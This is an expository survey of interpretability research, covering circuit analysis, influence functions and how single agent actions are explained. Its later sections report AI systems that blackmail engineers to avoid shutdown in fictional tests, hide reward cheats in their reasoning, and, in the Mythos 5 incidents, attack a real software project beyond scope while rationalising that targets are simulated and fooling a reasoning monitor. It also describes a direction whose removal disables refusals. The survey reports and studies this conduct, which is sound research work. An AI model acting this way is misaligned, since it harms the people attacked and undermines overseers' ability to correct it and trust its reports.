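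Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in all but the smallest model. This need not contradict Mahale, because accurate circuits can agree that often even if their errors are unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of examples, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. The case for a single mechanism in Pythia therefore rests on the transfer and patching experiments. Mahale didn't run equivalent experiments on GPT-2, so the better GPT-2 circuits could share a mechanism too.

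### What finite experiments can establish

Separately trained networks can differ in mechanism even if they behave alike. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s. All 30 were always right. Two hidden units were enough to carry the answer in ten of the networks, while nineteen needed three and one needed four.

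They also studied name-picking in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. They replaced the outputs of attention heads at the last word with those from a prompt with a different answer. A set of heads counted as sufficient if this switched the model's answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest sufficient set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. This test is narrower than the one behind Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit because it leaves out the heads that compute the answer at earlier words.

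The question of which pair of heads is sufficient can have a unique answer. In each of the five retrained models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was sufficient. Chen and colleagues found many circuits for the same task because they chose among thousands of connections and accepted any set that worked alone. Whether an explanation is unique therefore depends on the parts it describes and the test it has to pass, as well as on the model.

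A unique explanation may still be unstable. With a stricter threshold of 95%, the smallest sufficient set of heads in one model grew from two to three and then shrank back to two during the second half of training, because the best pair fell just below the threshold and then rose above it again. Accuracy stayed between 97% and 99% throughout.

He and colleagues also worked out how many experiments a claim about a mechanism needs. If α is the accepted chance of asserting a false claim, then on average:

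number of interventions ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

D* measures how much information each intervention gives for distinguishing the real mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. For an error rate of 5%, the minimum number of interventions is about 3 divided by D*, so a D* of 0.01 means at least about 300 interventions. If D* is zero, no amount of data is enough, as when an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs wants to distinguish two networks that behave identically.

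How much testing a claim needs also depends on its wording. Showing that "at most three heads suffice" takes only one working set of three, while showing that "no smaller set suffices" requires ruling out every single head and every pair. Across seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims of the first kind, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Ruling out all pairs in one model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

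Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and base their claims directly on that estimate. With 100 prompts, this led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts, 16%. A certificate guards against this kind of error but doesn't show what the heads compute.

### When prediction and control are enough

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues discuss the equivalent position for neural networks, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model.

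For some purposes, an explanation does not need to be unique. In five models that refuse most harmful requests, He and colleagues found a direction in the activations whose removal cut refusals from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. A developer can conclude that someone with the weights could disable refusals in these models, and this would still be true if removing another direction worked equally well.

An explanation can predict and control a model's behaviour and still be wrong about what the parts do. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the activations they have on other capital questions, the answers hardly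 changed. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model depends on. Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about any particular city, although the results of setting them to zero could suggest that they store facts about capitals.

The false explanation had predicted every earlier result. It failed in an experiment for which the two explanations made different predictions. Prediction is therefore a good standard only if the tests include cases where rival explanations predict different results.

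Some audits do not depend on which mechanistic explanation is correct. To check whether a lender's model uses an applicant's place of birth, an auditor can change that input and see whether the score changes. But when a developer says it has removed the mechanism behind a dangerous behaviour, the explanation may be accurate and the model still unsafe, because a second circuit may be able to produce the same behaviour. The auditor then needs evidence that no such circuit remains, which is hard to obtain. The choice of explanation also matters if the auditor has to predict what a model will do in situations that nobody can safely test, because explanations that fit every test so far may predict different behaviour in those situations.

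An auditor can report a claim about a model without having one true account of everything in it, as long as every account that passes the tests supports that claim. The XOR network computes XOR according to all 45,543 readings of it, so an auditor could safely report that, but not that a particular neuron computes NAND.

### A logic of inference

Some researchers have called for shared rules on what can be concluded from each kind of result. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, base their proposal partly on the history of neuroscience, where researchers repeatedly mistook an interpretable cell for a mechanism. They start from the principle that every inference depends on how the measurement is made. For example, Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components, rather than only the selected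 connections, raised the apparent accuracy of a shared core by up to 85 percentage points.

Hu and colleagues also want researchers to treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn. Researchers should then check whether the model uses the information they find in that unit, and distinguish *causal relevance* from *causal role*. Zeroing Yavuz's capital-city neurons showed that they are causally relevant, but not what their role is. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. The immediate effect partly reflects the shock to the rest of the system, so it is a poor guide to what the region does. After researchers learn the roles of several parts, they still have to establish how those parts depend on one another.

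The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions, and to change the level of description if the first one is unstable. The proposal sets no threshold for how much stability is enough, so it complements numerical rules like Mahale's. In the Pythia models, a list of exact connections would fail this test, because much of it changes from one search to the next. A description in terms of heads that find the earlier occurrence of a sequence and copy what followed it would be much more stable, since most of those heads belong to the core shared by all five sets of words.

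## How training explains why a model has the mechanism it has

Even if only one account of a circuit survived every test, it would not explain why the model has that circuit. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (2004) distinguishes a *triggering cause*, the event that sets off an effect, from a *structuring cause*, which made the system respond to that trigger with that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, but the hardware and programming are the reason that moving the mouse has this effect.

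Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever someone did earlier to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than the washing machine.

A circuit, like the thermostat's wiring, is the structure that responds to a trigger, and it doesn't explain why it exists. When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, the sentence is the trigger and the 26 heads are the structure. Wang and colleagues' account of those heads doesn't explain why training produced them. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that most mechanistic interpretability describes a model's computations but not why they developed.

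Ludwig's objection to Dretske also limits what training history can explain. We could cite someone's reasons to explain why they opened a window, even if we were convinced that they had existed for only five minutes. Similarly, a copy of GPT-2's weights that came about by chance would pick names in the same way as the original. History is therefore unnecessary for explaining how a model works now. It matters for other purposes, such as predicting whether the next model will have the same mechanism, or deciding what to change so that it won't.

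### What training keeps

Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the model's outputs. Unless developers add a separate penalty, training scores only the outputs, not how the model computed them, so if two mechanisms both give the right answers on the training data, the model can end up with either.

One of the two mechanisms may be a shortcut. For example, researchers train models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training sets, a sentence that shares most of its words with another tends to follow from it. A model can therefore score well by counting shared words, but it may then wrongly conclude from "the doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which models that scored well on ordinary test data failed on examples designed to break such shortcuts.

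Some structures in a trained model are left over from earlier in training. Certain neurons in image models respond to a single class of object, so they looked like good candidates for interpretation. Later experiments showed that they harm performance, and Biderman and colleagues report that they were eventually explained as remnants of early training. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of the training algorithm. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra is more careful and accepts that researchers can establish some things from the finished model alone, such as which neurons activate when a given property is present.

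The best-studied case of a mechanism's origin is the *induction head*, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that these heads formed abruptly in one set of models after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and that the models became much better at using earlier text at the same point. Removing the heads from a finished model shows that it now needs them, but not that their formation caused the improvement. To test that, researchers changed the architecture so that the mechanism could form within a single layer. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier than usual.

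The training data also affect which mechanism a model learns. In experiments with artificial sequences, models learned to use the context only if items came in bursts and many of them were rare. When the same content was spread evenly, the models stored the answers in their weights instead.

### Influence functions

Researchers often want to know which training examples lie behind a particular output. The direct test is to remove an example and train again, but that takes one training run per example. *Influence functions*, a method from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model. They suppose that one example had counted slightly more in training, and calculate how far the weights would have moved and what that would have done to the output:

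*I* = −∇*M*(*θ*\*, *z*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*_m, *θ*\*)

- *z*_m is the training example, and *z*_test is the case to be explained.
- *θ*\* is the full set of trained weights.
- *L* is the loss, or prediction error. Its gradient, ∇*L*, lists how quickly the error on the training example changes as each weight changes.
- *M* is the quantity of interest in the test case, often the model's error on it, and ∇*M* is its gradient. The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.
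- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how the slope of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the example's push on the weights into the distance they would move.

If *M* is an error, a negative score means that the example helped. Removing one of *n* examples should change *M* by about −*I*/*n*.

For example, suppose a bank's model is a single number, an estimate of how many thousands a borrower will repay. The bank fits it to four records, of 2, 4, 4 and 10, by minimising half the squared error, which gives the average, 5. Here *H* is 1, and the influence of the last record on the estimate is 5. The formula predicts that removing this record would lower the estimate by 5/4, to 3.75. Refitting without it gives 3.33. With 100 records, the predicted change would be within 1% of the true one.

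A model with 32 billion weights has a Hessian with about 10²¹ entries, too many to store. One common approximation treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two smaller tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 2 million stored numbers instead of a trillion. Another method, TracIn, avoids the Hessian by comparing the two gradients at checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, but it misses whatever happened between them.

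The formula also assumes that training ended at a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the error. Large models rarely reach one, and their Hessians often have no usable inverse. The standard fix adds a penalty for moving away from the current weights and predictions. This makes the calculation stable, but the score then estimates how the existing model would respond to a small change in the training data, which can differ from the result of a new training run.

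*Under the Influence* (2026) also lists influence scores' high sensitivity to randomness in retraining and their tendency to miss the effects of groups of documents as weaknesses. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each can have a small score even if the model learned the fact from them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data.

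The scores can still be useful for finding candidates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used them to study how a model with 67 million weights learned grammar, and checked them by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. The check did not show that the scores predict the size of an effect, and repeating it on a much larger model would have required more computing power than the researchers had.

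### Retraining on different data

Researchers can train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a regression that predicts the output from which examples were included, which takes less compute than removing examples one at a time. Each example's coefficient is its estimated influence. This still requires many training runs, so at the scale of large language models researchers usually remove whole categories of data.

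*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one such experiment, in which researchers trained three models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data differently to exclude material related to biological weapons. The filtered models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and further training could not easily bring it out. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, each model took about 2 × 10²² operations. That is a lot of computing for one comparison, and the comparison tests a category of data that somebody already suspected mattered.

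Removing training data can also change what a model learns from the rest. In another experiment in the survey, deleting some people's personal information could make a model memorise more of the personal information that remained.

Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse two questions about influence. The first is how each example affected a particular model, given the order of the training data. The second is what effect the example would have on average if someone shuffled the data and trained again. The answers can differ because examples used later in training have more influence. Someone investigating a deployed model needs the first answer, while a developer choosing data for the next model needs something closer to the second.

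### Insecure code and owls

Two experiments from 2025 show that people can read a model's training data and still be badly wrong about what the model will learn from it.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant that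 wrote the code, not on the flawed code alone.

Researchers at OpenAI later compared models' activations before and after this kind of fine-tuning. They found features that had become more active, the most important of which was associated with morally dubious characters, and changing these features changed how often the model misbehaved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that such features can also predict whether a fine-tuned model will be misaligned. Plausibly, the original model could already write as such characters, and strengthening this general tendency was an easy way to fit the new examples. The interventions support the first part of this explanation better than the second, because they show which features matter after training but not why training strengthened them instead of teaching a narrower rule about code.

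In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists, which had no visible connection to owls. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

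The effect generally did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers do not contain a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher then takes one small training step, a small step by the student towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's. Later work, which the survey also covers, traced the transfer to a small set of "divergence tokens", places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers, and found that the transfer depends on the model's early layers.

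### Teaching Claude Why

Developers can experiment more freely, since they can change the training and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this for a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

The team considered three possible causes. Training meant to make the model behave well might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, other training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had gaps that left older tendencies in place. They think the third was largely responsible. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. They suggest that the model, with little relevant safety training, treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and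 behaved as AIs do in science fiction.

The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it took the bad option in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI declines the bad option in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
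| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data carried over best to different situations, even though in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. The resulting model also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved test scores without a matching improvement on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

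The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats helped a little too, even though the tools were useless in those chats.

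These results are good evidence about what reduces the behaviour, but weaker evidence about what caused it. Uplifting stories could counteract a tendency that did not come from science fiction, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. A direct test would be to train a model from the start without the suspected stories, which the team did not report doing. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. In December 2026, Lindsey's team at Anthropic still said that alignment training often generalises poorly.

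The effect of a dataset also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different specification of how it should behave, and then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. An investigator who had only the fine-tuning data could not explain the difference.

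### What open weights leave out

When a developer releases only the weights, outsiders get the model's structure but lack most of the evidence about what caused it. What else they need depends on the question. Michaelov and colleagues say it can include data, checkpoints and gradients.

| Question about a model | What it takes besides the final weights |
|---|---|
| Does this answer repeat a training text? | The training data, in searchable form |
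| Which examples probably influenced it? | The training data and the loss used in training |
| When did this mechanism form? | Checkpoints |
| Would it have formed without certain data? | The data, the training code and enough computing power to retrain |
| Was it an accident of one training run? | Several runs with different random seeds |

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights but not its training text, so outsiders cannot remove certain kinds of sentence from that text and retrain GPT-2 small to see whether the name movers still form. They can run this kind of experiment on Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, which Michaelov and colleagues call the most open models because their developers also released data, training code and checkpoints.

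If a developer releases a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, outsiders can study what fine-tuning changed by looking for features that appear only in the later model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that such comparisons produce false positives, because fine-tuning can change how a model represents an old feature and make it look new.

### Hopes for a general theory

With a theory of learning, developers might not need a new experiment for every behaviour. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, and proposed calling it *learning mechanics*. They are optimistic because researchers can measure everything about training, including every weight at every step. They think the obstacle is that the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule interact in ways that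 are hard to calculate.

Simon and colleagues' best evidence includes networks simple enough to solve exactly and laws that predict a model's overall error from its size and training data. Like the physics of gases, the theory would mostly describe averages and other summary statistics. They say its goal should not be to describe everything, and they expect it to fail in many small or specially constructed cases. A theory of this kind could succeed completely and still not explain why one bank's model penalises years at an address, because that may depend on peculiarities of the bank's records.

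Biderman and colleagues also want such a theory, but are blunter about how far away it is. Developers can forecast a model's overall error before they train it, but they can't reliably forecast which passages it will memorise. No one knows how to choose training pictures so that when an image generator is asked for a person in a given profession, the proportion of women it produces matches their actual share of that profession. Having the same proportion in the training data is not enough.

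## Explaining a single action from stated reasoning, replays and internal states

Training can explain why a model tends to behave in a certain way, but an investigator often has to explain one action in one run. If an AI agent has done something nobody asked for, the investigator can read the reasoning it wrote at the time, question it afterwards, or examine its activations. They can also restart the model from just before the action, change something it reads, and see whether it does the same thing again.

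### Stated reasoning

A *self-report* is a model's explanation of why it produced an output, and the report's *faithfulness* is how well it matches what the model computed. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) contains a simple example of an unfaithful self-report. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and used an attribution graph to trace the features behind its answer, 95. One path estimated the sum at about 92, while a parallel path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together these results gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

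Schools teach that method, and Haiku presumably learned to describe it from people's explanations. It learned to add from corrections to its answers, which didn't require its description to match its calculation. The reply gives a good argument that 95 is correct, but it misdescribes how Haiku got that answer. Haiku may have had no access to its own method, so the false description doesn't show that it was hiding anything.

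Haiku gave its explanation after it had answered. Newer *reasoning models* write out their working first, so the answer can depend on what they wrote. That makes the text better evidence, but a model can still leave out something that influenced it. Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, while others stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it.

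Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the hint involved unauthorised access, Sonnet mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Sonnet's unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than its faithful reasoning (2,064 tokens against 1,439), so brevity does not explain the omissions. The team also trained models in six artificial environments where a cheat earned the reward. The models learned to use the cheat on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

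A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but a plan with many steps is harder to carry out that way. These rates therefore probably overstate how much is missing from the written reasoning on a long task.

More recent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During one of its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Mythos 5 and other current models into simulations of that situation and analysed their full reasoning. Of the runs in which a model went on with the attack, between 11% and 57%, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

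In a broader set of simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). When investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. These results mean that an investigator can't conclude much from finding no mention of harm or of being tested. Neither result is a rate of unfaithfulness, though, because a question can prompt a thought that wasn't there before.

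Reasoning can also be easy to read and still mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three other incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during tests. It said the models had apparently believed the targets were part of a simulation, because they kept writing that they were. In September, after a longer study, the company withdrew this explanation and conceded that it had relied solely on the models' own statements. It also found that software that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the software to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed.

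### Questions and introspection

If models could observe their own activations, investigators could trust their answers more. To test this, Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the pattern for capitals, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. It did so before the pattern had affected any text it could read back, so it was not inferring the answer from its own words.

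Even with the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. In 100 runs with nothing added, it never claimed to detect anything. At these rates a "yes" is informative and a "no" is nearly worthless. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a certain concept was active. If the model denies it, the probability falls only to 44%:

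(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

A thought that arises naturally may be weaker than a planted one, and harder to detect.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. Its judgement about whether it had intended the word therefore drew on its internal state, but the reason was made up.

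Answers also depend on how and when the investigator asks. In the September study, Anthropic paused the record of the Mythos 5 incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By the time it carried out the plan, almost none did. Describing the question as a private note that no operator would read raised the acknowledgement rate from 13% to 27%. When the model did admit some risk and the researchers asked why it was going on, it backed away from the admission in 56% of cases and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

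### Turning activations into text

Researchers can also use a separate model to interpret activations. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. The training questions had known answers and covered, for example, the instructions that had produced the activations. The team then tested the oracles on models that withheld information, such as a secret word that a model would give clues to but never state. On all four tests, the best oracles matched or beat earlier tools that use a model's internals. On three, they matched or beat every other method, including methods that only question the model.

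For its incident studies, Anthropic mainly uses *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), a tool from May 2026 that writes a paragraph about an activation without needing a question. An autoencoder learns to convert its input into another form and then rebuild the input from that form. In an NLA, that form is text, so the paragraph has to hold enough information to reconstruct the activation.

It is hard to check what such tools write. Researchers can mark a tool's answer right or wrong when they have planted a secret, but in a real investigation they don't already know what the activations contain. An accurate statement may also reflect only the text the model has just read, since activations carry information about that text. For example, a tool might write "the network is real" because the text contains evidence for it, even if the model hasn't drawn that conclusion. The language model that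 writes the description may also fill gaps with plausible inventions. Rebuilding the activation from the description is only a partial safeguard, because a description with a false detail can still be good enough to rebuild it.

Anthropic applied NLAs to the Mythos 5 incident in its September study. The model referred to a simulated environment in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), the NLA text indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding reasoning contained no doubt about the simulation. Interpreting the 19% requires knowing how often NLA text indicates a real environment when the environment is simulated. A second tool measured how closely each activation resembled those that usually come before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, it found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with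 8.2% in a matched control.

Anthropic counts the agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence, but concludes only that the results "weakly" suggest a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. In a third result, the NLA text repeatedly indicated rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 told questioners that its actions were harmless, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic cautions that the model was writing a justification at that moment, so the tool may just have described the text.

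### Replays of the UK incident

A replay can show what influenced an action without relying on the model's account of itself. The investigator restarts the model many times from a saved point, edits something it reads, and compares how often it takes the action:

effect of an edit = share of edited replays with the action − share of unedited replays with the action

The logic is the same as in patching, except that the investigator changes the model's input instead of its activations.

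UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do. In the July test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues concentrated on the most serious run, in which the model attacked the software project. The attack failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

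A model can take in only so much text at once, so on long tasks software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The investigators produced such a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to act against the project's maintainer. The model's own version used words such as "persona" for real people, so the investigators first made the wording neutral. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 225 replays for each of ten models, 25 at each of nine levels from no clarifications to all 16. Another model simulated the outside world's responses, so no action reached a real person.

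With each summary, the investigators either let the model carry on with its task or asked it about the target. Once they had added about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its conduct did not change, and it went on with the attack in all 25 replays with the full 16 clarifications. The study counts preparing or attempting an attack as going on with it, as well as completing a harmful action.

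An explicit prohibition had a large effect. When the summary contained all 16 clarifications and a section telling the model not to attack, the model went ahead in only 3 of 25 replays. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues still find the three cases concerning, though they note that developers would normally put such a limit in the instructions, not in a summary.

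Five other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. For some of them, this gap between answer and action depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The investigators left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it so often recognised that the replays were simulations.

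The experiment doesn't establish that Mythos 5 knew it was harming someone and continued anyway, because the question draws the model's attention to harm and the task does not. People absorbed in a job can also overlook something they would recognise immediately if asked. The investigators suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of the training.

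They also conclude that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning it tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. To study this, they listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. Another was that the clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, and every one supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

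That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and readers are less likely to notice a bad argument when its conclusion is true. The comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 made these mistakes more often than less capable Claude models, so a simple lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

### Where Anthropic agrees and differs

Anthropic analysed the UK incident separately. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The attack was therefore the likely outcome given everything that had happened up to that point. The result also fits AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models it compared.

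Anthropic and AISI differ on why newer models do better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Across AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 took an unauthorised attack to the final stage in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often, which gives AISI good grounds for its doubt. Anthropic's explanation has some support too, because the company found in September that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them, researchers would need tests that the newer models can't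 tell from ordinary work.

They also differ slightly on how broadly the findings apply. Järviniemi and colleagues limit their findings to cybersecurity exercises. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic describes the underlying failures as "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these".

Anthropic's September replays of the earlier Mythos 5 incident add detail on what does and doesn't stop the model:

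| What the researchers added | Went on without it | Went on with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| One line stating that the target was live on the public internet | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| A reminder of the task's scope, just before the next step | 100% | 10% |
| The same reminder, three steps earlier | 100% | 60% |

As in the UK replays, evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. With the stronger signs in the first row, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The single line in the second row stopped the original plan completely, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

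One plain statement was enough in this incident, while 16 clarifications were not enough in the UK one. Where the statements appeared may explain the difference. In the last two rows, a reminder had much less effect after the model had taken three more steps. The UK clarifications were part of a summary of earlier work, whereas the single statement was in the latest output the model had received. The two incidents also involved different tasks, so position may not be the whole explanation.

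### How much of the action this explains

The firmest findings are about what made a difference in a particular situation. For example, AISI can say with some confidence that a clear prohibition in the summary would probably have stopped Mythos 5 at that point, and that more facts about the maintainer probably would not have. Anthropic puts the most trust in written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is debatable for explaining what caused an action, since those methods assume that the model knows its reasons and reports them honestly. Anthropic itself has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, as in replays, than in any single rate.

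Different methods also give fairly good support to the claim that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the earlier incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence that way at only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but something about the context kept it from doing so. The claim that it privately doubted the simulation is much less certain, because it rests mainly on the activation-to-text tools and on inconsistent answers.

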